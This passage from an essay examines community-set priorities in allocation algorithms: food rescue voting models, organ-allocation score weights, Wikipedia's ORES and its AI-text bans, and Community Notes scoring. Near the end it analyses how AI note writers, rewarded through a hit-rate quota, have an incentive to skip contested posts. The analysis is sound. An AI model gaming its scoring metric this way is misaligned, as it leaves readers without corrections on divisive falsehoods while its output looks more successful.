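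The product also has a technical weakness, because it depends on where one starts counting. Suppose every group already saved $100 under an existing programme, and the department counted total savings. The second proposal would then score 101 × 201 × 201, or about 4.1 million, and the third 151³, or about 3.4 million. The second proposal would now rank higher, although each proposal's effects would be the same as before. A community would have to agree on what counts as zero before adopting the rule.

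How often the choice of rule matters depends on the decisions being made. When Moore and colleagues chose the benefits at random, the two rules disagreed about 17% of the time. In existing datasets, they disagreed in only about 1.5% of cases from a collection of moral dilemmas and 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine.

Participants in both experiments knew exactly what each option would do for everyone, so their answers concern conflicts of interest. A rule that suits those conflicts can do badly when people disagree about what the options will do. In the town, the forty residents who believe M2 expect method A to avert no deaths. If the health system multiplied the residents' own valuations, A would score zero, even if the other sixty expected it to save a thousand people. The forty would have a veto over A, though their only objection is that they expect it not to work.

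## Allocation systems whose priorities were set by the people concerned

The participants in these experiments divided drinks and imaginary savings. Some real services have also asked the people who run or depend on them to set an algorithm's priorities. Two American examples are a food charity and the national system for allocating donated organs. In both, nearly everyone agrees on the purpose, and the difficulty is deciding how much each consideration should count.

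### A food charity's voting models

412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, takes food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away and sends volunteers to drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers used to choose every recipient, and on a busy day each handled more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' work and share the food more fairly.

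Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year designing a system for allocating donated food with three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. From earlier interviews, they took the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. The factors were travel time, the number of clients the recipient serves, the poverty rate, income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood, the time since the recipient's last donation, the total donated to it over three months, and whether the food was a common type.

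Each participant then chose one recipient from each of 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor. Fifteen people finished the whole process, and ten of them preferred the model learned from their choices to the rule they had written. On 50 new pairs, the learned models agreed with people's answers about 83% of the time on average, and the written rules about 78%.

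One man kept his written rule although it matched only 76% of his answers, while the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices. A staff member's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her learned model favoured short journeys because comparing the pairs had reminded her of daily operations. She chose the learned model because she thought it better reflected what mattered in practice. The way the researchers asked therefore affected which priorities she expressed, and someone had to decide which answer represented her priorities.

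### Forty-six votes for the staff

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all eligible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, under which each model gives a recipient one point for every other recipient it ranks lower.

All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose everyone within each group agrees, and the groups rank three pantries as follows:

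| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Northside | Midtown | Parkview |
| Recipients and volunteers | 43 | Parkview | Midtown | Northside |
| Donors | 11 | Midtown | Northside | Parkview |

Midtown wins with 111 points, ahead of Northside with 103 and Parkview with 86, although only 11 of the 100 voters ranked it first. In the real system, the top twelve recommendations often didn't include any group's first choice, and several participants asked to see those first choices as well.

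Each group's votes are divided equally among its members, so one staff member has about as much influence as five people from recipient organisations. The participants gave staff so much weight mainly because staff know the whole operation. That knowledge is a good reason to trust their predictions, for instance about whether volunteers will accept a long drive, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much a poor neighbourhood's need should count against a volunteer's time. The voting rule can't give staff more influence over predictions than over value judgements, because each model combines both in a single set of weights.

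Staff had predicted that volunteers would care most about short journeys, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs equal weight. A staff member wondered whether she had been hearing only from people who complained.

### What the charity's algorithm changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity received between March and August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices.

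| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the less favoured half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 gives everything to one recipient) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm came fairly close to the most equal distribution that opening hours and types of food allowed. It also shortened the journeys. Since it improved on both need and distance, the old distribution can't have been a deliberate trade-off between them. Lee and colleagues attribute the old distribution partly to dispatchers' tendency to remember organisations they had recently used.

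The comparison was a simulation, so it could not show whether recipients would have accepted the food or volunteers would have collected it. It also does not show that the participants' votes produced the improvement, because a formula that the researchers chose themselves, using the same factors, might have improved on the overworked dispatchers' decisions just as much.

The evidence that participation affected people's attitudes is more direct, though it comes from interviews with a small group of volunteers. All of them said the charity's openness to different groups made them see the algorithm and the organisation as fairer. Eight said they were reassured that others shared their guiding principles, which fits the later statistical finding that these participants mostly agreed on what counts in a recipient's favour. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff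 gave little weight to poverty and food access. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because everyone had contributed to it.

The participants therefore settled the priorities and the division of votes, while the researchers chose the list of factors, the linear models and the Borda rule. The measured data included distances and poverty rates but no estimate of how much food people would eat or how much would spoil, although preventing waste is part of the charity's purpose. Participants had mentioned how quickly a recipient could hand food out, but the final list of factors doesn't include it. The charity had no contact details for the people who eat the food, so staff at the recipient organisations took part on their behalf. In the finished design, a dispatcher still makes the final choice from the recommendations, and nearly all the participants welcomed this.

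### How a composite score ranks patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, under a federal agency called the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Its older rules sorted patients into classes, so a patient just outside a distance boundary could rank below everyone inside it. *Continuous distribution* replaces the classes with a single score for each patient and each organ offer:

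S = Σ_k w_k r_k

Here r_k is a rating between 0 and 1 for one consideration, such as how urgently the patient needs a transplant, and the weight w_k is the number of points available for it. The weights add up to 100. Lungs were the first organ to move to the new system, on 9 March 2023 (Jiang, Alderete and colleagues, 2026).

To help set the weights, OPTN ran public exercises that asked people to compare considerations in pairs and say how much more one mattered than the other. Someone who thinks urgency matters three times as much as distance would give urgency 75 points and distance 25. Expert committees then used the answers alongside simulations of the effects of different weights. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes a similar process for kidneys and pancreata. A concept paper in 2021 and a request for feedback in 2022 were followed by committee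 decisions on considerations and rating scales, public input and a first request for modelling.

A weight means little without its rating scale, which experts design. In 2025 the committee for lungs considered two scales for the points a patient gets for being near the donor. Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, the points fall to half of the maximum on the first scale and to a quarter on the second. The committee paired the first scale with a weight of 18 and the second with a weight of 15. A patient down to half the points loses 9 under the first combination, while one down to a quarter loses 11.25 under the second. The combination with the lower weight therefore penalises long distances more, though members of the public who saw only the weights would probably have guessed the opposite.

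### One pair of lungs, two weightings

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights used to allocate lungs before and after a change that took effect in May 2026. Suppose two patients could receive the same pair of lungs. Dana is more likely to die while waiting and harder to match, and her hospital is far from the donor. Eli is in less danger, and his hospital is close. Neither is a child or has donated an organ. Their ratings on these factors are invented and stay fixed to isolate the effect of the weights.

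| Consideration | Dana's rating | Eli's rating | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Difficulty of matching (blood type, antibodies, height) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Childhood or past organ donation | 0 | 0 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Ease of placement (nearness to the donor) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | 15 |
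| **Score with old weights** | **39.0** | **37.0** | | |
| **Score with new weights** | **38.5** | **39.9** | | |

Dana gets the lungs under the old weights, and Eli gets them under the new ones. The two patients would tie if OPTN raised the weight on placement to about 12.9 points and shrank the other weights in proportion. Two committee members could agree on every goal and every fact about these patients, but one who wanted 12 points for placement would choose Dana and one who wanted 14 would choose Eli.

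However, they might disagree about the weight for different reasons. Few people care about short flights for their own sake. Short flights save money and may make an organ easier to place, so the points for distance depend largely on a prediction about how the whole system will work. The points for past donors depend on both a value and a prediction. One member of the public who commented on the new weights wanted more points for living donors, both to recognise their sacrifice and to encourage other people to donate. Evidence could show whether the extra points encouraged donation, but not how much gratitude past donors deserve.

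### The dispute over distance

Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report higher transplant rates in early analyses of the 2023 score, though access remained unequal. ConsultantLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change* describes a conference study in which fewer of the sickest patients died while waiting.

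In October 2025, HRSA reported that more organs had been going to patients out of sequence since the new system began. This means that the organisation placing an organ skipped people higher on the list. In 2024 this happened to about 15% of lungs. HRSA suspected that wider geographic sharing had made the lists harder to work through, and OPTN's Board asked the Lung Committee to propose changes.

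The committee met on 17 November to consider simulations of three options. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), all three cut the typical distance that lungs travelled by about 100 nautical miles. Two also reduced the number of transplant centres among the first 25 places on a typical list from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly under those two options, but within the margin of error. Children seemed likely to lose some access, as did short patients, who already wait longer and are more often women.

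HRSA and the committee both wanted an orderly system with few deaths, but they disagreed about what a higher weight on distance would do. HRSA's representative pointed out that compliance with the list had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 change had altered allocation most, and not in the West. This regional pattern is better evidence than a comparison of dates, but it does not show that adding points for distance would reverse the fall. Committee members replied that compliance had improved over the previous two months without any change to the score. One member also calculated that working through twenty patients could take at least 11 hours however close their hospitals were, because centres get an hour to answer the initial offers and then half an hour for each patient.

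HRSA's representative said that the 2023 system could not be given sole credit for better outcomes, because other things had also changed. The same caution applies to blaming the system for the rise in skipped patients.

In the committee's first vote, twelve members recommended leaving the weights alone while monitoring the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine picked the steeper distance scale with a weight of 15, and three abstained. The second vote drew on the committee's technical knowledge but did not count as support for making a change.

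Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15 as an emergency measure. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), the committee was uncomfortable changing the system at that time, and the deadline had limited its modelling. Under the resolution, public comment had to begin within six months of the change taking effect, and the change would lapse after twelve months unless the Board adopted, amended or replaced it.

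OPTN reduced every weight except distance by the same proportion. Factors such as urgency and blood type therefore kept their values relative to one another but lost value relative to distance. OPTN made this change after hearing from its experts and before asking the public. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, objected that the Board had overruled a unanimous committee and complained that patients did not know when the new scores would apply.

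The change had not yet been implemented in February 2026 (OPTN, 2026). OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* announced its implementation in May, and the public could comment until 3 July. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* asked people to oppose the change and said the Board would vote again after the comment period. Without a further vote, the emergency measure would lapse around May 2027.

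Reversing a bad change may take longer than introducing it. HRSA expected to see effects on compliance in about two months. But an analyst from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which evaluates allocation policies, warned the committee that deaths on the waiting list are so rare that changes are hard to detect quickly. Patients who wait longer may also be in worse health by the time they receive a transplant, which a count of deaths would miss. A short trial could therefore show the benefit HRSA hoped for before it showed the harm the committee feared. In June 2026 a Board member was still asking for figures by organ type to judge the lung decision, according to OPTN (2026).

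The original score drew on public exercises, simulations and committee judgement, but the Board settled the 2025 dispute by a vote when there was still little evidence. The patients who commented afterwards could object to the weight, but their objections were not binding.

### The unfinished kidney score

Kidney allocation has not reached this stage. In October 2023 the Kidney Committee was still reviewing weights and rating scales. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023) lists the committee's ground rules, which include recognizing that "different backgrounds and experiences produce different values" and looking for common ground on higher goals.

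OPTN paused the kidney project in July 2025, the same month HRSA asked for revisions to a separate proposal for placing kidneys more quickly. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) listed the pause again in November. That month, while debating lungs, the Board also discussed how its decision would affect restarting work on other organs. The composite score for kidneys therefore appears to remain a draft in late 2026, with kidneys still allocated under the older rules.

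### Letting participants choose the objective

The charity's participants could set weights, but they could not replace the voting rule, and lung patients could not replace the weighted sum. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking participants about the objective itself. Each participant i reports how much they value what they would receive, u_i, and also how much they dislike inequality. The system then maximises the sum of

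v_i = u_i − α_i D_i − β_i A_i

D_i is the average amount by which other people do better than participant i, counting those who do worse as zero. A_i is the average amount by which other people do worse than participant i, counting those who do better as zero. The weights α_i and β_i show how much the participant minds being behind and being ahead, respectively.

Suppose two food pantries can share a truckload. The larger pantry values the whole load at 10, the smaller one values it at 8, and each values a part of the load in proportion. Maximising the sum of u_i gives everything to the larger pantry, for a total of 10. Now suppose both pantries report α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Under that division, the larger pantry's v is 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9 and the smaller one's is 0 − 0.2 × 10 = −2, for a total of 7. If the larger pantry instead gets four ninths of the load and the smaller one gets five ninths,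 each has a benefit of about 4.44. There is no inequality to subtract, so the sum of v is 8.89, the highest possible.

Shirali and colleagues call the fall in the original total (here 10 − 8.89 = 1.11) the *loss* and the rise in the new total (here 8.89 − 7 = 1.89) the *gain*. They prove that the loss, as a share of the original total, grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people take part. The gain can be many times larger than the loss.

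Neither the loss nor the gain can be negative, because the best allocation under each objective scores at least as high on that objective as any other allocation. A positive gain is therefore no evidence that the participants' objective is better. A designer can use the sizes of the loss and gain to see how much would be given up by respecting people's concern about inequality, if they really have that concern.

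One participant may bear much of the loss. The larger pantry's benefit falls from 10 under the original objective to 4.44, a ratio of 2.25. In the worst case, this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of participants. A pantry that knew it would lose might also understate its dislike of inequality, so the designer needs a way to get honest answers.

Mathematics can be used to work out what would be given up under a chosen objective, and participants' reports determine how much equality matters. The designer still chooses the possible objectives and adds up the results. Participants who wanted to protect the worst-off pantry, whatever the loss elsewhere, would need a different way of combining their answers. The method also doesn't help with a dispute over predictions. If people at the smaller pantry expect the food to spoil at the larger one, they might report a strong dislike of inequality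 when their real concern is waste.

### Whether to build the system at all

All these methods begin after somebody has decided that an algorithm will allocate something. Bondi and colleagues think the affected community should be a partner from the start and should judge whether a project is good for it, which means the community might decide that it doesn't want the system.

The 2020 paper *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* argues that collecting individual preferences is not enough for democratic control, using the example of an algorithm that assigns students to schools. A parent who ranks five schools has no way to say that the district should improve the worst of them. Similarly, a food pantry that compares two imaginary recipients can't ask the food charity to collect more food.

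Bondi and colleagues also reject the weaker test of whether a project improves on the present situation, partly because people's preferences depend on their circumstances, and those who have had little may ask for little. The food charity's evaluation is open to this objection because it compared the algorithm with current practice and included no responses from the people who ate the food.

Evidence about a system's effects would help the community decide. Designers can say what is technically possible, but they also choose whom to consult, which partly determines who counts as the community. In the food charity's case, donors and drivers might welcome an algorithm that the pantries' clients would reject.

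Refusal is also more realistic for some services than for others. The charity could have kept its dispatchers and hired more of them. Transplant patients have to be ranked because there are too few lungs for all of them. OPTN could still ask patients whether distance should count beyond its effect on the organ, before asking how many points it should be worth.

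## Wikipedia and Community Notes

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can refuse an AI system outright, and they did so twice in 2025 and 2026. The social network X instead lets AI systems contribute to Community Notes, a programme in which users write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. AI systems now write more than half of the notes that X displays. Both communities want readers to have accurate information but have argued for years about how to provide it.

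### What Wikipedia's editors agree on

Wikipedia's editors share the aim of a free and reliable encyclopedia, and their core content policies make that aim more specific. Editors must write objectively, use reliable and verifiable third-party sources, and add no original research (Information Age, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*).

These policies already include a choice of means. An editor who witnessed an event may not describe it from memory, because other editors could not check the description. The community leaves out some true statements so that strangers can verify one another's work.

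The policies also leave room for disagreement about what the encyclopedia should contain. "Deletionists" want selective coverage and remove articles with weak sources, while "inclusionists" would keep more of them. They disagree partly about predictions, such as whether volunteers can maintain so many articles, and partly about what a good encyclopedia is.

The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit organisation, owns the servers and employs engineers, but it leaves nearly all decisions about content to the volunteers. They discuss proposals in public and try to reach consensus. Each language edition makes its own rules.

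### How editors shaped an edit-scoring service

Anyone can edit most articles, and on the English Wikipedia changes appear immediately, so volunteers called patrollers look for damage afterwards. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) estimate in *ORES* that checking all 290,000 daily edits across the language editions, at ten a minute, would take 483 hours of work a day. A model that removes the safest 90% of edits from the queue would cut this to about 48 hours.

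The Wikimedia Foundation's prediction service, ORES, went online in July 2015, according to *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020). It estimated the probability that an edit was damaging, and volunteers could use that number in their own tools. Editors labelled many of the training examples themselves, using an interface that hid who had made each edit.

Patrollers said they wanted to treat vandals very differently from newcomers who had broken a rule by mistake. The labelling form was therefore changed so that editors could record separately whether an edit was damaging and whether its author had acted in good faith, and the engineers trained a model for each question. Earlier tools had concentrated on removing damage quickly, and Halfaker and Geiger blame the impersonal treatment that newcomers received for a steady decline in the number of editors. A tool that keeps bad text out of the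 encyclopedia can therefore also drive away people who would have improved it later.

Someone also had to decide how high an edit's score should be before anyone acted on it. With a threshold of about 0.3, the English model flagged 12% of edits and caught 75% of the damaging ones. About 21.5% of the flagged edits were damaging. Out of 1,000 edits, a patroller would check 120, find about 26 damaging ones and miss about nine. This saves a patroller a lot of work, but a bot that reversed every flagged edit would also undo about 94 good ones.

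PatruBOT, a volunteer's bot on the Spanish Wikipedia, made this kind of mistake because it reversed edits that scored above a threshold that was too low. Editors collected examples of its errors on a public page and agreed that it should stop until someone fixed it. A volunteer administrator then blocked its account without help from the Foundation. Its successor, SeroBOT, used a higher threshold. Hardly any of this required technical training, since editors only had to recognise good edits that the bot had undone.

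Editors sometimes disagreed with the engineers' measurements. A volunteer on the Basque Wikipedia noticed that a model of article quality gave too much weight to links to categories. Removing that feature slightly lowered the model's measured accuracy, which was only a proxy for what editors wanted, but editors reported that the ratings matched their idea of quality better.

Editors on the Dutch Wikipedia initially opposed a quality model. They doubted that an algorithm could measure the aspects of quality they cared about, did not want a model built for English, and objected to changing the encyclopedia for everyone. They approved a trial after learning that the model would use better data and their own quality scale, and that each editor could choose whether to see its scores.

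The Foundation's ORES team, which never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers, had to approve every model. Volunteers had more control over how people used the scores than over which models existed.

### The summaries that editors stopped

The Foundation kept more control over its next AI project, which aimed to put simplified, machine-written summaries at the top of articles. It marked each summary "unverified" and tested them with people who had installed a browser extension. In June 2025 it announced a two-week trial on Wikipedia's mobile site. Editors responded with dozens of objections, and the Foundation paused the experiment that month.

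Staff had planned to consult editors beforehand. A Wikimedia Foundation task describes a survey, scheduled for late May, about "moderation workflows" for the summaries. It offered options for adding, removing and checking summaries, which would be useful to editors who wanted summaries, but those who wanted none had to say so elsewhere.

Many of the objections were predictions about results. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes an editor who expected "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. A trial could have tested part of this prediction, for instance by checking summaries for errors and asking readers what they had understood. Damage to a reputation is harder to study safely, because a trial can detect it only after it has happened.

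Another editor argued that individual people's mistakes and biases even out when many people work on an article, whereas a summary would give one unreliable writer the most prominent place on the page. Like the jury theorem, this argument assumes that people's errors are fairly independent, and Wikipedia's editors may share some biases. But the objection is also about procedure, since even an accurate summary would put text that no editor had written above text that many had negotiated.

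### The rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's volunteers made their own rules on AI-written articles in several steps. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia allowed editors to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for rapid deletion. On 24 November it adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to write new articles from scratch. The guideline still let editors add AI-written paragraphs to existing articles. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors had seen the guideline as a placeholder.

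A stricter version followed on 20 March 2026, after months of heated debate, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may not use language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). They may accept basic corrections to their own writing after checking them, and they may use the models to translate articles from other language editions. The vote was 40 to 2, in a community with tens of thousands of active editors. The rule is Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. Guidelines allow occasional exceptions, and any substantive change to this one should reflect consensus.

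Other editions have similar rules. In February 2026, almost two-thirds of participants in a vote on the German edition supported a ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The Ukrainian edition adopted a ban in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). The Ukrainian rule allows AI translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result. Since the autumn, Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste text containing traces of a chatbot.

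The English guideline justifies the ban by its expected results, stating that AI-generated text "often violates" the core content policies. Wikipedia's page on large language models mentions invented references, biased text and false statements about living people. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

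Editors also object to the work that AI-written text creates for other people. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors take enough care that others don't have to clean up after them. A chatbot can write an article in seconds, but a volunteer may need an hour to find that the article's sources don't support it.

Some support for the ban does not depend on AI errors. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), based on an interview with the volunteer Ellia Lebleu, describes the ban as a way to protect a "purely human-written corpus". Objections to AI use therefore differ in whether better models would remove them.

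| Objection | Would it remain if AI text were as accurate as a careful editor's? |
|---|---|
| Models invent sources and make unsupported claims | No |
| Volunteers have to check and repair the text | Partly, because someone would still need to check it |
| Machine-written summaries displace text that editors negotiated | Yes |
| People should write the encyclopedia | Yes |

The 40 votes for the ban do not show how many editors held each objection. As in the town's survey, it would help to follow up by asking editors whether they would still support the ban if AI-written text passed the same checks as human writing.

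Wiki Education, which helps students and other newcomers contribute to Wikipedia, has come closer to judging AI text by its results. In its review, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it does not treat accurate text as a problem just because AI wrote it. But it flagged 178 of 3,078 articles and has warned that AI text is often not supported by the sources it cites. So even people who would accept AI writing in principle had reason to discourage it.

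A ban on a method is also harder to enforce than a standard for results, because anyone can check whether a source supports a sentence but can't be certain who or what wrote it. According to Heise online, the guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors propose notes, and other contributors rate each one as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then predicts the rating that rater u will give note n:

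r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the general mean, and i_u is higher for raters who are generous to notes in general. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place raters and notes on a single axis, which the algorithm infers from patterns of agreement. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product f_u f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoint explain.

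The algorithm chooses all these values to minimise the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on large terms:

Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15 (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, so when either could explain a note's support, the algorithm mostly attributes the support to viewpoint. X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm, already used the 0.40 threshold.

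Suppose 100 people rate each of three notes as helpful or not helpful. Eighty belong to one camp, with f_u = 1, and twenty to the other, with f_u = −1. Everyone has the same baseline, μ + i_u = 0.2. Without the penalties, the share of the larger camp that finds a note helpful is 0.2 + i_n + f_n, and the share of the smaller camp is 0.2 + i_n − f_n. Averaging the two shares removes f_n, so i_n is that average minus 0.2.

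| Note | Larger camp (80) | Smaller camp (20) | Supporters | i_n without penalties | i_n with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 10% | 74 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Broadly accepted | 70% | 70% | 70 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Lopsided | 100% | 40% | 88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

X would show only the broadly accepted note, even though the partisan one has four more supporters. When the calculation includes no penalties, the size of each camp doesn't affect the result, so the larger camp can't get a note shown by numbers alone.

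The lopsided note also passes, although most of the smaller camp found it unhelpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a threshold that requires high enough predicted ratings in both camps, but in this simple case 40% is enough. Konya and colleagues' rule for mental-health objectives was stricter because it required minimum support in every demographic group. Community Notes lets strong support in one camp make up for weaker support in the other, though X's further checks may stop some lopsided notes.

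The penalties also make the score depend on how many people have rated a note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that they have roughly the effect of nine extra ratings of zero. If r̄ is the average amount by which k ratings exceed what the rest of the model predicts, then

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with an r̄ of 0.50 needs 36 ratings to reach the required 0.40, and one with an r̄ of 0.60 needs 18. This protects against a few friends approving a bad note, but it delays good ones. A helpful rating can also push a note from just above the threshold to below it. For example, if the rest of the model predicts a rating of 0.7 from a generous rater, a rating of helpful, which counts as 1, exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, less than the required 0.40.

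### Accuracy, sharing and the notes nobody sees

The notes that X displays have done well in studies. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Another study it cites found that reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. A third estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

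However, notes usually appear late. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours and research showing that about 80% of a post's engagement happens before its note appears. If a post would otherwise get 100 reposts, 80 of them before the note, cutting the remaining 20 by 46% prevents only about nine. This helps explain why other work Laprevotte cites found that notes have a limited effect on engagement with misinformation overall, even though they can have a large effect on individual posts.

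X publicly displays about 9% of proposed Community Notes, and it never shows any on 91% of the posts that have at least one proposed note. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard examined false election claims and found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of them (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

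A note can fail because people reject it, because the camps disagree, or because too few people rate it. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that passed every main test except the 0.40 threshold. A third would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day. These notes failed for lack of attention, and the camps may not have disagreed about them.

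Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already displayed. The measures include support and opposition in each camp. In a replay of about 857,000 notes, the rule selected 75% of the notes X had shown, typically 0.9 hours sooner, and 35,945 that X had not shown. Raters chosen to resemble the population found these additional notes about as helpful as the ones that only X's algorithm had selected.

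### AI writers with a bridging score as their target

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, with only people rating them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. By September 2026, the number of notes newly displayed each day had risen by 86%. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X has offered since February 2026. X's model Grok drafts these notes, and contributors suggest improvements.

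An AI writer must first pass tests on its last 50 submissions. At least 95% must contain working links, for example, and a model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total number of its notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

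X's own system, the Community Writer, is by far the largest. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. One of its models learned from notes that people had found helpful. Other models choose which posts are worth a note, reject weak drafts, and delete published notes that early ratings suggest will fail. The bridging score determines which human-written notes X displays and, now that it is part of an AI system's objective, what that system learns to write.

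This gives AI writers a reason to avoid contested subjects. A writer that skipped posts on which the camps disagree might raise its hit rate from 10% to 20%, and could then publish ten times as many notes. Miller and colleagues present their selection model mainly as a way to avoid posts that too few people will see. But the model predicts whether a post will get a note that raters find helpful, so it may also rate a false claim that divides the camps as a poor candidate.

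An independent field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), had more modest results. Raters found 13% of an AI writer's notes helpful enough to display, compared with 18% of human notes. They rated 1% of the AI's notes unhelpful, compared with 4% of human notes. The AI submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which lowered its scores.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, stress that users decide which notes appear. Users do make that final decision, but DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme, so one company determines much of what people get to rate. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw no need for an alternative, but some may have arrived too late or left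 the work to the AI writers.

The two communities publish text differently, which helps explain why X welcomed AI writers and Wikipedia did not. On X, a bad note stays hidden unless enough raters approve it, and the quota limits how many bad notes a writer can submit. On the English Wikipedia, a bad paragraph is public at once and stays up until a volunteer notices it, so the same model would do more harm there with the same error rate.

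### Whether agreement across camps tracks truth

Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, and the algorithm scores the note on the approval that raters' viewpoints don't explain. Neither step checks the facts directly. Agreement between opposing camps can still be good evidence that a note is accurate, depending on how each camp makes mistakes.

Suppose each camp approves 80% of accurate notes and 30% of inaccurate ones, and their errors are independent. Both camps will then approve 64% of accurate notes (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of inaccurate ones (0.3 × 0.3). An accurate note is therefore about seven times as likely as an inaccurate one to be approved by both camps, compared with 2.7 times as likely to be approved by a single camp. If one camp instead approves 10% of notes whether they are accurate or not, the ratio for joint approval falls to 2.7. If both camps share a misconception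 and approve 20% of accurate notes and 80% of inaccurate ones, joint approval is more likely for inaccurate notes.

| How the camps judge | Accurate notes that both approve | Inaccurate notes that both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Both usually recognise accurate notes | 64% | 9% |
| One ignores accuracy and rejects nearly everything | 8% | 3% |
| Both share a misconception | 4% | 64% |

The 97% accuracy figure suggests that shared misconceptions were rare among the notes in that study. But those notes were about COVID-19 and vaccines, where medical evidence was often available even though people argued bitterly. The figure also does not measure how many accurate notes went unseen because one camp rejected them.

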